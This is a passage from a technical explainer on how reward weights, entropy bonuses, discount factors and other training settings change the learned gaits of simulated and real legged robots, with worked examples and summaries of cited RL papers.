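(w₂ − w₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0

so E₂ cannot exceed E₁. The same argument shows that raising the weight on a positive term can never reduce that term.

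When Khandelwal and Gupta raised both of their tracking weights by 14%, the velocity error increased by 7%. This could happen even with perfect training, because the tracking reward also includes turning and is not the same measure as the error. But imperfect training or chance differences between the two runs would explain it more easily.

With several weights, the possible settings divide into regions. One behaviour is best throughout each region, and the best behaviour changes only at the borders. This matches another finding in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, where many different weight settings led to solutions the search had already found.

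The shape of the set of achievable results determines the range of weights over which each behaviour stays best. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study problems with finitely many states and actions, scored by long-run averages. They prove that the achievable results form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and that each corner is the result of a deterministic policy. A corner remains best over a range of weights, and then the optimum jumps along an edge to the next corner.

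The cart's Pareto front is a smooth curve with no corners, because its position cost, 1/(2k), and its effort cost, k/2, always multiply to 1/4. Each ratio of weights therefore gives a different point on the curve. A real robot has continuous states and actions, so its front could have curved stretches, where behaviour changes gradually, as well as corners and straight edges.

Luo and Pappas also prove that the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove the same for discounted rewards, except in rare special cases. The jump in behaviour can still be large, because a different action in one state can be enough to change everything the robot does.

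A simple walker might have two states, upright and mid-step. From mid-step it always returns to upright, where it can either stay or take a step. The policies "stay" and "step" differ only in the action they choose when upright, but the walker stands still for ever under "stay" and walks under "step".

Points on the edge between these two policies are mixtures of them, and Luo and Pappas give a formula for the randomness each mixture requires. To average half the walking speed, the walker must step with probability 1/3 each time it is upright and otherwise stay put. The step probability is below 1/2 because a walker that steps less often spends more time upright and so has more chances to step.

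### Values change gradually, policies may not

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) collects results about small changes of any kind to a reward function, including changes to its weights. The paper and its experiments are about language models, but the basic theorems apply to any discounted-reward problem in which rewards and dynamics vary continuously.

The first result concerns values. If two reward functions never differ by more than e at any step, the best achievable returns differ by at most

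e / (1 − γ)

If the reward changes by at most e per step, the return of any fixed policy changes by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ). The highest return therefore can't change by more than that either. In the gait example, moving w by 0.01 changes the reward by at most 0.1 per step, because running has an energy of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest return can change by at most 10. It changes by 8, from 40 for running at w = 0.16 to 32 for walking at w = 0.17.

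The guarantee for policies is weaker. The best policy changes continuously with the reward if each state has exactly one best action and this remains true for all nearby reward functions. If two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy from one to the other.

Xu proves this by working backwards from the values of all the actions at the tie, raising the value of one tied action by a small amount ε and computing the reward function that would produce the new values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε and makes the raised action the only best choice. A policy that divides its choices evenly between tied actions also jumps. With two tied actions, the probability of choosing the favoured one rises from 50% to 100%.

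The theorem shows that any tie can be broken by some tiny change in the reward, but the change an engineer makes may not break it. Changing a weight slightly causes a jump only if the tied behaviours differ in the term that weight multiplies. For example, a symmetrical robot on flat ground can start walking with its left foot or its right. Both choices use the same torque and energy, so changing the torque or energy weight will never break the tie between them.

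The bound on values covers changes to the reward, not to the robot or its surroundings. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes an agent that can collect a reward of 10 if it gets past a treadmill, or a reward of 1 elsewhere. The agent must be faster than the treadmill to get past it. If it is only slightly faster, a tiny loss of motor speed reduces the best achievable reward from 10 to 1, ignoring discounting. An equally small change in the reward function could not cause such a large drop.

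### What a jump costs

The bound on values has a useful consequence. Suppose an engineer changes the reward by at most e per step, and the best policy switches from policy 1 to policy 2. Judged by the old reward, policy 2 scores at most e/(1 − γ) lower than it does under the new one. Under the new reward, it scores at least as well as policy 1. Policy 1, in turn, scores at most e/(1 − γ) lower under the new reward than under the old. So the switch costs at most

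2e / (1 − γ)

by the old reward. In the gait example this limit is 20, and the true cost is much smaller. At w = 0.16, running returns 40 and walking 36, so a robot that walks when it should run moves at half the speed but still earns 90% of the best return.

A jump like this becomes a problem when the two behaviours differ in something the reward leaves out. If the reward included everything the engineer cared about, the two behaviours would be almost equally good, however different they looked, and it would hardly matter which one training produced.

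Suppose the runner lifts its feet 8 cm and the walker only 3 cm, and training is on flat ground. The reward has no term for foot height, so it does not reflect the difference. A 5 cm kerb then stops the walker but not the runner. The resulting damage is unrelated to e and can be as severe as a broken robot.

The inward-turned legs of some of Jeon and colleagues' humanoids may be a mild example, because they made little difference to the baseline reward.

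A reward can also include the right term but give it the wrong weight. With the MIT Humanoid's termination penalty of 100, falling immediately becomes the best policy once the best available reward for staying up drops below −1 per step. Just past that point, falling and staying up have almost the same return, although an engineer who has to pay for repairs would clearly prefer the robot to stay up.

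Xu proves a related result about incomplete rewards, where the true reward consists of the part used for training and a missing part. The trained policy cannot be the best one for the true reward if, in some state it reaches, one of the best actions by the training reward also beats the policy's average on the missing part. The theorem does not bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one.

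### Smoothing the switch with randomness

One way to remove the jump is entropy regularisation, the bonus for randomness that SAC adds to the reward with coefficient α. With this bonus, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the best action. Each action's probability is instead proportional to

exp(Q / α)

where Q is the action's value, with future entropy bonuses included. Two actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities, and as the reward changes, probability moves gradually from one to the other.

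The gait example shows the effect if we leave out the trot and let the policy choose among the other three gaits once, at the start of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, each gait's return is 100 times its score. The table shows what happens when w moves from 0.16 to 0.17.

| α | Mean speed at w = 0.16 | Mean speed at w = 0.17 | Change in speed | Return given up at w = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
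| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −50% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.12 | −44% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.42 | −10% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 1.09 | −3% | 29% |

At α = 1 the switch is almost as sharp as before. At α = 10 the change in speed is a fifth of its original size, and the return falls by 5%. At α = 100 the speed barely changes with the weight, but the robot stands still in a quarter of its episodes.

Only the average speed changes smoothly. At α = 10 and w = 0.16, the robot runs in 59% of episodes, walks in 40% and stands still in 1%. It never moves at the average speed of 1.58 m/s. If the engineer turns off the randomness after training and always takes the most likely option, the behaviour jumps again, from running at w = 0.16 to walking at w = 0.17.

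Xu proves a general version of the smoothing effect. With entropy regularisation, a reward change of at most e per step shifts the policy's probabilities in any state by at most

e / (2α(1 − γ))

The shift is the total probability that moves from some actions to others. The formula guarantees continuity for any α above zero, but the guarantee is weak at the values of α an engineer might want. With a reward change of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, α would have to be 50 to guarantee a shift below 10 percentage points. The entropy bonus for an even choice between two actions would then be 35 per step, which would overwhelm the reward of 0.4 for running.

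The formula describes the worst case, so a smaller α may smooth the policy well enough, as it does in the table. But the proof assumes a policy that can divide its probability freely between separate actions. Neural-network policies for robots usually draw their actions from a single bell curve, so they can't split cleanly between two distinct movements.

### How often a small change crosses a switch

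The theory can predict where a jump will occur once the available behaviours are known. Nobody has a list of those behaviours for a real robot, so we cannot use the theory to estimate how likely a 10% change in a weight is to cause a jump.

Only a few of the jumps in energy can be large. As the energy weight w rises, the energy used by the best policy can only fall, and in the gait example it falls by 10 units in total. At most one jump can therefore be larger than 5 units, and at most ten can be 1 unit or larger. The same reasoning applies to any robot, but only to the quantity whose weight is changing. Foot height and other quantities outside that term may change a great deal when the best policy switches, even if the energy hardly changes.

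The odds also depend on the starting weight. If the starting weight in the gait example is chosen at random between 0.1 and 0.5, with equal chances for equal percentage ranges, a 10% increase crosses one of the two switches about 12% of the time. Real starting weights are not random, and an engineer who raises a penalty until the robot stops moving, then backs off slightly, ends up right beside a switch.

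Researchers disagree about how common jumps are, partly because they have different problems in mind. Ingebrand and colleagues describe the best policy as mostly continuous in the reward, with sparse jumps. Their example is an agent on a grid whose reward is c times its position x. It should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so the best policy changes only at c = 0. They accept that someone could construct a problem with many more jumps but say they do not see this in practice. They base this on their impression of their own simulated tasks, not on a count of jumps.

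Xu considers ties common, based on an argument about text, where many different wordings can be equally good answers. That argument doesn't carry over directly to a walking robot, because joint targets vary continuously and the reward usually includes several penalties that give similar movements different scores. Jeon and colleagues' reward, for example, penalises every change in the joint targets, so two slightly different ways of taking a step will rarely score exactly the same.

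Xu's continuity theorems also assume that a small change in the robot's state or action causes only a small change in the reward and in what happens next, which does not always hold for legged robots. A foot that just clears an obstacle and one that just catches it can lead to very different results, and a termination penalty applies in full as soon as the robot tilts too far. The bound on values still holds in these cases, because its proof only adds up differences in reward, but the guarantee of a continuous policy may not.

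Xu's theorems concern the true best policy, so their largest omission is training. Xu notes that algorithms such as PPO add noise of their own, which can push a policy from one near-tied behaviour to another even when the reward stays the same. Training can also miss the best policy by a wide margin, and the theory offers a way to detect this. A small change in the reward can switch the best policy, but it can't make the best return drop sharply. If training with a slightly different weight produces a policy that also scores terribly under the old reward, a shift in the optimum can't explain the low score.

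Khandelwal and Gupta report a failure at height and tilt weights of −12. The policy they trained at −10 could still be used at −12, where its height and tilt penalties would grow by only a fifth. Unless those penalties were already very large, it would still score far better than a robot that fails. The best policy at −12 must score at least as well as this one, so the failure came from training or from the simulator's freezes.

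## How training settles on one behaviour among several

PPO and SAC improve a policy in small steps, so they can stop at a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a very different policy would score higher. Changing a reward weight can therefore change which behaviour training ends on, even when the best policy stays almost the same.

### Standing still

Suppose the command is 1 m/s and a robot moving at speed v receives

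exp(−(1 − v)²/0.25) − wv

at each step, where w is the weight on effort and effort rises in proportion to speed. Standing still earns 0.018 whatever the weight.

| Effort weight w | Best speed (m/s) | Reward at best speed | Slowest speed that beats standing still (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.86 | any |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

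The best speed barely changes down the table, but the gap that training has to cross keeps widening. For a robot at rest, the tracking reward rises by only about 0.15 per m/s of extra speed, because the bell curve is nearly flat that far from the commanded speed. Once w exceeds 0.15, starting to move adds more penalty than tracking reward, so standing still becomes a local optimum, but it becomes the best policy only when w reaches about 1.05. Between those values, a robot at rest that tries only slightly faster movements will stay at rest.

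The trap is usually worst early in training, because an untrained robot jerks its joints and wastes torque, and the random variations that PPO adds to its actions incur penalties too. If an untrained robot uses four times as much effort as a trained one at the same speed, a weight of 0.125 penalises it as much as a weight of 0.5 would penalise the trained robot. An engineer who checks the weight only against a trained gait will not notice the problem.

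A robot can also move on from a poor behaviour it learns early, as Fu and colleagues' quadruped did when it stood still early in training and then learned to move. Liang and colleagues' robot, trained with an energy weight of 1.5, stood still at high commanded speeds. It may have stayed with that behaviour even though another would have earned more reward. Scoring the policy trained at a weight of 1.0 with the 1.5 reward could test this. If that policy earned more than standing still, training at 1.5 had missed a better behaviour.

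### When falling pays

Staying upright takes more effort for a biped than for a four-legged robot, which can stand with almost none. Suppose a clumsy biped receives a reward of 0.5 per step for tracking and a penalty of 0.5w. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward adds up to 100 times its value per step.

| Penalty weight w | Reward per step | Value of staying up | Value of falling now |
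|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.1 | +10 | −5 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | −10 | −5 |

At w = 1.2, falling earns a higher total reward (−5) than staying up. The two are equal at w = 1.1, so raising the weight from 1.09 to 1.11 is enough to reverse the choice.

These figures are for the clumsy policy. A skilled biped might earn 0.9 per step for tracking and lose only 0.2w, which leaves 0.66 per step at w = 1.2 and a total of 66 for staying up. Running is still by far the best behaviour. But a quick fall has an advantage of +5 over the clumsy policy's −10, so PPO makes falling more likely. Episodes then become shorter, and the robot gets less practice at staying up. The DHAV1 runs in which every episode ended with the body on the ground fit this pattern.

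### Three common fixes

One fix is to clip the total reward at zero, so that a step worth −0.1 counts as 0. Staying up then never has a negative value, so the robot cannot gain by falling. The engineer has to add the termination penalty after the clipping, or the clipping will remove it.

Clipping the reward at zero hides the differences between bad movements. If the tracking reward is 0.2, penalties of 0.3 and 3 both give zero, so a policy early in training gains nothing by reducing its penalty from 3 to 0.3. Clipping also favours jerky motion. If a robot earns 0.5 for tracking on each of ten steps and receives a penalty of 0.4 on each, its total reward is 1. If the same total penalty of 4 falls on a single step, that step counts as zero and the other nine add up to 4.5.

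A survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step before a fall, avoids these problems. In the biped example, a bonus of 0.2 raises the reward per step from −0.1 to +0.1. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, use a bonus of the same size for MiNI-Q, a 270-gram quadruped. The bonus is small compared with their tracking reward, which reaches 3.0 when the robot matches the target forward speed perfectly.

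A large bonus can push the robot back towards standing still. Suppose each step of moving earns 0.1 more than standing but carries a 1% chance of a fall, which has a penalty of 5. Without a bonus, standing is worth 0 and moving about 2.5. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, standing is worth 20 and moving about 12.6, because a fall now also means losing every later bonus. Standing is worth more than moving once the bonus exceeds about 0.05.

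The third fix is a penalty curriculum, which starts the penalty weights low and raises them during training, as the software for *Versatile Loco-Manipulation* does. The robot learns to move before effort is penalised heavily, but it may learn a gait that the full penalties would have ruled out, such as the foot-tapping of Fu and colleagues' robots without an energy penalty. Training changes the gait by small improvements, so if the penalty increases after the robot has learned to tap, the result may be gentler tapping rather than an efficient trot. The designer must also choose how quickly to raise the weights.

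Flores Alvarez and colleagues give some indirect evidence on how policies respond to a changing objective. Their curriculum changes the task instead of the penalties. At 5,000 and 10,000 rounds, the robot starts from harder falls and must adopt more varied postures. In four training runs, the average reward for body orientation dipped briefly at these points and then recovered. In preliminary attempts, however, introducing very different postures all at once made training unstable.

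### The width of the tracking reward

A tracking reward of the form exp(−e²/s) depends on the width s as well as its weight. The table gives the reward for two widths, with the speed error e in m/s.

| Error e | s = 0.25 | s = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.000000015 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Cutting the error from 0.3 to 0.2 m/s adds 0.15 to the reward with the wide curve and 0.0003 with the narrow one. The reward barely changes with the error when the error is large compared with √s, which is 0.5 m/s for the wide curve and 0.07 m/s for the narrow one. Raising the weight is not a practical fix, because at an error of 0.3 m/s the narrow curve would need a weight about 900,000 times as high to match the wide curve's slope.

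The narrow curve is more useful close to the target. MiNI-Q's typical speed error on hardware was 0.037 m/s walking upright and 0.050 m/s walking upside down. The scores for steady errors of those sizes differ by at most 0.005 on the wide curve and by 0.15 on the narrow one.

Flores Alvarez and colleagues trained with s = 0.005, which suits their robot because it is slow. They tested it at 0.15 m/s, so even standing still leaves an error small enough for the narrow bell curve to provide a useful signal. Their reward also includes a penalty of 0.5 times the squared error, which keeps growing as the error grows. The penalty is steeper than the bell curve only when the speed error is above about 0.19 m/s. Without the penalty, a robot commanded to move at 1 m/s would get no useful signal from this reward until it was already close to the right speed.

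The MIT Humanoid can run at about 3.5 m/s. Even with the tracking reward's width of 0.5, a robot standing still when commanded to run that fast would earn practically nothing for tracking, and small changes in speed would not help. Jeon and colleagues varied the commands during training, so the robot probably learned from the slow commands first and extended the same gait to the fast ones.

### Early habits

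PPO and SAC learn only from what the current policy or earlier versions of it have done. If the robot never tries a behaviour, there is no data to correct a low estimate of its value.

Random variation alone is unlikely to get a standing robot to walk. Suppose that to take a stride, the robot has to move a joint target by at least 0.5 radians in one direction for ten time steps in a row, and the noise in its actions has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians. The chance that the noise is large enough is about 0.6% at one time step and, if the noise is independent at each time step, about 1 in 10²² for ten in a row. In practice the robot has to learn from partial strides, which help only if they already score better than standing.

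The MIT Humanoid's inward-turned legs are probably left over from early training. Jeon and colleagues think the most likely cause is that this stance makes the robot more stable from side to side, which helps it avoid ending episodes early when it has had little training. The trained robot no longer needed the added stability, but it kept the stance, which appeared to make it worse at turning at high speed.

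Jeon and colleagues' shaping experiment supports this explanation. Potential-based shaping straightened the legs, although in theory it does not change which policy is best. The theory does not hold exactly here, because they left the discount factor out of the shaping formula. The leftover effect equals direct shaping at 1% of the weight, or at most 0.04 per step for the leg term, compared with 15 for perfect tracking. A change in the best policy is therefore unlikely to explain the straighter legs, and a different path through training is a likelier explanation.

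### Cliffs in the return

The MIT Humanoid's policy network has about 144,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a policy with some return, so the return forms a landscape over the parameters, and training climbs it. If the landscape has sharp drops, a small difference between two training runs can lead them to different policies.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped this landscape for 27 standard test problems, including ten simulated robots and twelve Atari games. They trained policies with PPO and then changed the network parameters, first in random directions and then along the gradient, the direction that should raise the return fastest. Returns often changed much more sharply along the gradient. They counted a drop as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 along the gradient and the fall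 was at least a quarter of the range of returns in the plot. They found occasional cliffs in almost every problem.

To test whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues chose 12 policies next to a cliff and 12 others, and trained each a little further with PPO and A2C, a related algorithm without PPO's clipping. Across eight combinations of settings, A2C lowered the return by 0.3% to 8.5% at the cliffs and mostly raised it elsewhere. PPO changed the return by at most 0.2% at the cliffs.

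These losses are far smaller than the 50% drop that defines a cliff. But PPO also changed the return by no more than 0.4% away from the cliffs, so it may have avoided large drops mainly because its updates had little effect anywhere. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings were not well tuned, that how sharp a drop looks depends on the scale of the plot, and that they did not identify which part of PPO prevents the large drops.

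The earlier plots in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) look much gentler, with almost spherical peaks around policies trained with PPO and SAC for four simulated robots. In the same paper, plans that list every motor torque in advance have far more separate peaks. The two sets of plots are compatible, because a smooth peak at the end of training does not rule out cliffs along the way, and the gradient direction can cross a cliff that random directions miss.

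### One update away from a fall

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, used a single training update as a more natural disturbance. They took 600 policies from runs with PPO, SAC and TD3, which, like SAC, learns from stored steps. From each policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each with a different batch of data, and measured the return after each one. The simulated physics and the tested policies had no randomness, so the changes in return came from the parameters.

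Many of the policies lost at least half of their usual return after some of the updates, and the worse ones did so after about one update in ten. The frequency of these drops differed greatly between policies with the same average return. In one pair of policies for a one-legged hopper, the fragile one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the steady one stayed upright and could be slower.

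Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failed updates of policies already known to be fragile. The robots moved almost identically until one made a sudden misstep. The two-legged walker fell, which ended its episode. The simulated cheetah's episodes continue after a fall, and it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though some cheetahs recovered. A policy can therefore have a good gait and still be very close to failure, and an engineer who tests only the last policy of a run might see the result of either a good or a bad update.

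Rahn and colleagues also blended pairs of policies by averaging their parameters in different proportions. Blends of two policies from the same run almost always worked, even when the policies were at least 100,000 updates apart. Blends of policies from different runs often earned less than a tenth of the return of the worse original policy. They conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours, which would be consistent with the persistence of early habits.

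The working blends fit this idea better than the collapsed ones do. Swapping two units in a neural network, along with all their connections, reorders its parameters without changing what it computes. But averaging the parameters of the original and the reordered copy can produce a network that fails. A failed blend therefore doesn't prove that two runs learned different gaits, because they may have learned the same gait in differently ordered networks.

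### Why the landscape can be rough

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explain how a tiny change in the parameters can have a large effect on the return. Suppose the change moves the robot's path by a small distance d, and the gap then grows by a factor of e^λ at each step. It reaches full size after about ln(1/d)/λ steps. From then on the two robots behave quite differently, but discounting has scaled down the rewards that follow. The difference in return is therefore roughly proportional to

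d^a, with a = −ln γ / λ

If λ is below −ln γ, discounting outpaces the growing gap and the return changes smoothly. If λ is above −ln γ, a is less than 1 and the landscape can be rough at every scale. With γ = 0.99, this happens when the gap doubles in fewer than 69 steps, or 0.69 seconds at 100 steps per second.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated machines. For a simple pendulum, the return varied smoothly with the parameters. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that moves chaotically, they estimated the exponent a at about 0.43, so making a parameter change 100 times smaller makes the difference in return only about seven times smaller. For the hopper, the return was smooth with a discount factor of 0.8 and very rough at 0.99.

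The formula gives the worst case, and the actual landscape can be smoother. For example, if the reward is the same everywhere, the landscape is flat however chaotic the robot's motion is. Wang and colleagues also tested policies with random parameters rather than trained ones. In a stable gait, small disturbances die out, so the landscape may be much smoother around a policy that walks well than around an untrained policy. Rahn and colleagues found that the landscape was smooth around some policies taken from training and rough around others.

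*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that ending an episode when a humanoid falls makes the objective discontinuous. This mainly hinders algorithms that calculate gradients through the simulated physics. Ending episodes early works well for PPO and SAC, which estimate improvements from sampled actions instead.

Those sampled actions also smooth the landscape. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024), a follow-up paper, shows that an algorithm of this kind climbs the return averaged over the random variation in the actions. Averaging blurs the fine cracks, which helps explain how training can succeed on a rough landscape. Too little variation leaves the surface rough, and too much can erase a narrow peak. Training failed in both cases in the paper's example, a hopper learning to stand.

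They also prove, for a simplified problem with one state and known action values, that a policy can't be stuck at a strict local peak as long as some randomness remains. Training could still get trapped at standing still, because the randomness can shrink during training, and a policy that stands still with no randomness left can be at a local peak.

### Later tests

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeated Rahn and colleagues' measurement for PPO on four simulated robots with ten seeds each. They also tried two remedies. The first, from Rahn and colleagues, rejects any update that makes bad outcomes after the next update noticeably worse. The second adds a penalty during training on situations where the predicted returns include extreme values. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update.

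| Robot | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Penalising extreme returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The measurements confirm that one update can change the return greatly, especially for Walker2D. Both remedies helped on three robots but made HalfCheetah worse. Jabs and colleagues attribute this difference to the critic, whose predictions already matched the actual variation more closely for HalfCheetah than for the other robots. Four robots are too few to test that explanation properly.

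The training algorithm also affects how fragile a policy is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which improve a network by scoring many randomly altered copies of it. The paper measures how much random change a trained network can take before half of its altered copies fail at the task. Policies from evolution strategies tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much change as those from PPO, depending on the definition of failure. The tasks were simple control problems and grid worlds, so the ratio may differ for walking robots.

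None of these landscape studies varied a reward weight, so they bear only indirectly on specification brittleness. A 1% change in a weight slightly alters the first update, and on a rough landscape the two runs can then drift apart over thousands of further updates, much as they would with a new seed. Through this drift, a slightly higher torque weight could lead to a better gait as easily as a worse one. The traps, by contrast, push behaviour in a consistent direction. Over many seeds, a higher effort penalty should make more robots stand still, although a single pair of runs could easily show the opposite.

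## Training settings that act like reward weights

A training script has dozens of settings besides the reward weights. Some are part of the objective, so changing them can change which policy is best, just as changing a weight can. These include the discount factor, the number of decisions per second, the scale of the reward and, in some software, the episode length. The learning rate, batch size, network size and training length are not part of the objective and affect only how close training comes to the best policy. That still matters when the weights are wrong, because the best policy for a wrong reward may produce unwanted behaviour.

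### Discount factor and control rate

The discount factor applies per step, but a stride or a fall takes a certain number of seconds. If each step lasts Δt seconds, a reward's influence drops to about 37% after

T = Δt / (1 − γ)

seconds, which is a convenient measure of the objective's time horizon.

| Discount factor | Horizon at 50 decisions a second | Horizon at 100 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
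| 0.97 | 0.67 s | 0.33 s |
| 0.99 | 2 s | 1 s |
| 0.995 | 4 s | 2 s |

Sabatini and colleagues ran their legged robots at 50 decisions a second, with a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for SAC. The reward weights were identical, but PPO's horizon was three times as long, so the two algorithms optimised different objectives.

Their reward for the Unitree G1 humanoid gives 3 per step for perfect tracking and subtracts 200 for a fall. A fall also forfeits future reward worth up to 300 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 at 0.97, so the total reward lost is up to 500 or 300. If a careless step leads to a fall one second later, that maximum, discounted back to the step, is about 303 at 0.99 and 65 at 0.97. The effort of a more careful step is immediate, so discounting barely affects it. For this choice, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.97 is like cutting every weight connected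 with the fall by 78%.

SAC nevertheless matched PPO's total reward on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the humanoids, so the shorter horizon did not visibly reduce reward. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the discount factor, because the algorithm changed too.

An engineer who changes the control rate can preserve the horizon by setting

γ_new = γ_old^(Δt_new / Δt_old)

which turns 0.99 at 50 decisions a second into 0.995 at 100. The weights need correcting as well, and by different amounts. Arora and Ratha (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head*, multiply each weight for their Unitree Go2 by the length of the time step, which keeps an ordinary term's total per second the same at any control rate. Their reward also penalises the squared change in joint targets from one step to the next, and the squared change in that change. In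 half the time, a smoothly moving joint target moves half as far, so the first of these terms shrinks to a quarter. The table gives the effect of doubling the control rate on several kinds of term, assuming the software multiplies all weights by the step length and the robot moves exactly as before.

| Reward term | Contribution after doubling the rate | Weight needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
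| Speed tracking, torque | unchanged | unchanged |
| Change in joint targets, squared | 1/4 | 4 times |
| Change in that change, squared | 1/16 | 16 times |
| One-off penalty for a fall | 1/2 | 2 times |

The fall penalty halves because it applies in a single step, which is now half as long. The smoothness rows hold only for smooth motion. The noise PPO adds to actions is usually independent at each step, so it does not shrink when the steps get shorter. Early in training, when this noise causes much of the penalty, a weight sixteen times as large could penalise movement far too heavily.

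### Episode length

Whether episode length affects the objective depends on how the software handles time-outs. The critic in SAC learns to predict a target of the form

r + γmV

where V is the predicted value of the next state. The factor m should be 0 after a fall and 1 otherwise, including after a time-out. Sabatini and colleagues store the state just before each reset and recompute its value whenever SAC reuses that step, since a value saved at the time would soon be out of date. With this correction, episode length affects which situations the robot practises but not what counts as a good policy.

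If the software treats time-outs as falls, a reward of 1 per step is worth only (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) when n steps remain. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this value averages 90 over an episode of 1,000 steps and 37 over one of 100 steps. The policy usually doesn't receive the time as an input, so it has to act on something like this average. Making episodes ten times shorter therefore reduces the value of staying up by 59% but leaves the fall penalty unchanged.

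### Reward scale, normalisation and clipping

Under SAC, multiplying every weight by the same number c does change the best policy, because the entropy bonus does not grow with the weights:

cr + αH = c(r + (α/c)H)

Here H is the policy's entropy. Multiplying the reward by 10 is therefore the same as dividing α by 10, and the best policy becomes less random.

SAC can automatically adjust α to reach a target entropy. In the long run, this cancels a change in reward scale, because α grows in proportion to the reward, but the adjustment can be slow. Sabatini and colleagues made about 160,000 updates, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for the logarithm of α. If each update moves the logarithm by about that much, as is typical of the usual optimiser, a tenfold change in α takes about 115,000 updates, more than two-thirds of training.

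The entropy target then controls the trade-off between reward and entropy, as α did before. Sabatini and colleagues present their method as needing a single configuration for all robots, but their list of settings gives the two humanoids an entropy target scale of 0.5 and the other robots 0.167. They also changed PPO's entropy coefficient from 0.005 to 0.008 for the G1 and 0.01 for the H1. Both changes alter the objective, even though the reward functions stayed the same.

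Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested how much reward scale matters for SAC on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and a humanoid. In one version of their automatic search, they varied the weights over wide ranges, which changed the scale and the proportions together. In the other, they rescaled the weights to a fixed total and searched for a separate overall multiplier. When they also searched the hyperparameters, the median score for Ant was 8,199 with the separate multiplier and 7,625 without it. For the humanoid, the scores were 6,033 and 5,846, a difference that could be due to chance. The best settings they found multiplied the reward by about 7.4 for both robots.

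PPO is less sensitive to reward scale because most implementations subtract the average advantage and divide by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor common to all the rewards in the policy update.

Some training software also normalises the reward, dividing it by a running estimate σ of the spread of rewards or returns. A constant σ would only change the reward's scale, but σ depends on the weights and on how well the robot is doing, so it changes during training. Raising the torque penalty, for example, can increase σ, which shrinks every other reward term. With SAC and a fixed α, the policy then becomes more random, even though the engineer changed only the torque weight.

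Clipping the reward after normalisation can stop increases in a weight from having any effect. Suppose σ is 5 and the software limits the normalised reward to between −10 and 10. A fall penalty of 100 becomes −20 when divided by σ and is then clipped to −10, the same value that a penalty of 50 gives. Apart from its effect on σ, any weight above 50 gives the same result, so a weight sweep from 50 to 200 would suggest that the robot hardly responds to the fall penalty. If σ later drops to 2, all penalties above 20 are clipped to the same value.

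Subtracting the average reward is riskier. If the average is b per step and the discount factor is γ, subtracting it lowers the value of staying up by b/(1 − γ), because b is no longer deducted once the robot has fallen. The subtraction therefore acts like a negative survival bonus. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the value of staying up drops by 50, which may be enough to make falling worthwhile under a poor policy.

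### Randomised physics

When engineers vary friction, motor strength and other simulated physics during training, the objective becomes the return averaged over these conditions, so the range they choose affects which gait is best. For example, suppose a fast gait returns 100 on a floor with good grip and 20 on a slippery one, while a careful gait returns 80 on both. If a fraction p of the floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 100 − 80p, which beats the careful gait only when p is below 25%. Raising p from 20% to 30% therefore makes the careful gait best without any change in the reward.

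Arora and Ratha changed a reward weight twentyfold to suit a training setting outside the reward. They trained part of the policy network to predict the robot's motor torques, and penalised the robot for torques that differed from the prediction. In simulation, averaged over five runs, this reduced power use and jerky motion with only a small loss of speed tracking. They set the penalty weight to −0.01 when the predictor was learning and to −0.0005 when they turned its learning off. An untrained predictor probably makes much larger errors, so a much smaller weight gives a similar penalty.

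They also warn that the weight needs retuning whenever the randomisation or the robot's sensor inputs change. They suspect these changes alter how complicated the relation between state and torque is. They present no sweep, so it is unclear how much a slightly wider range of friction would change the weight needed.

### Tuning weights and settings together

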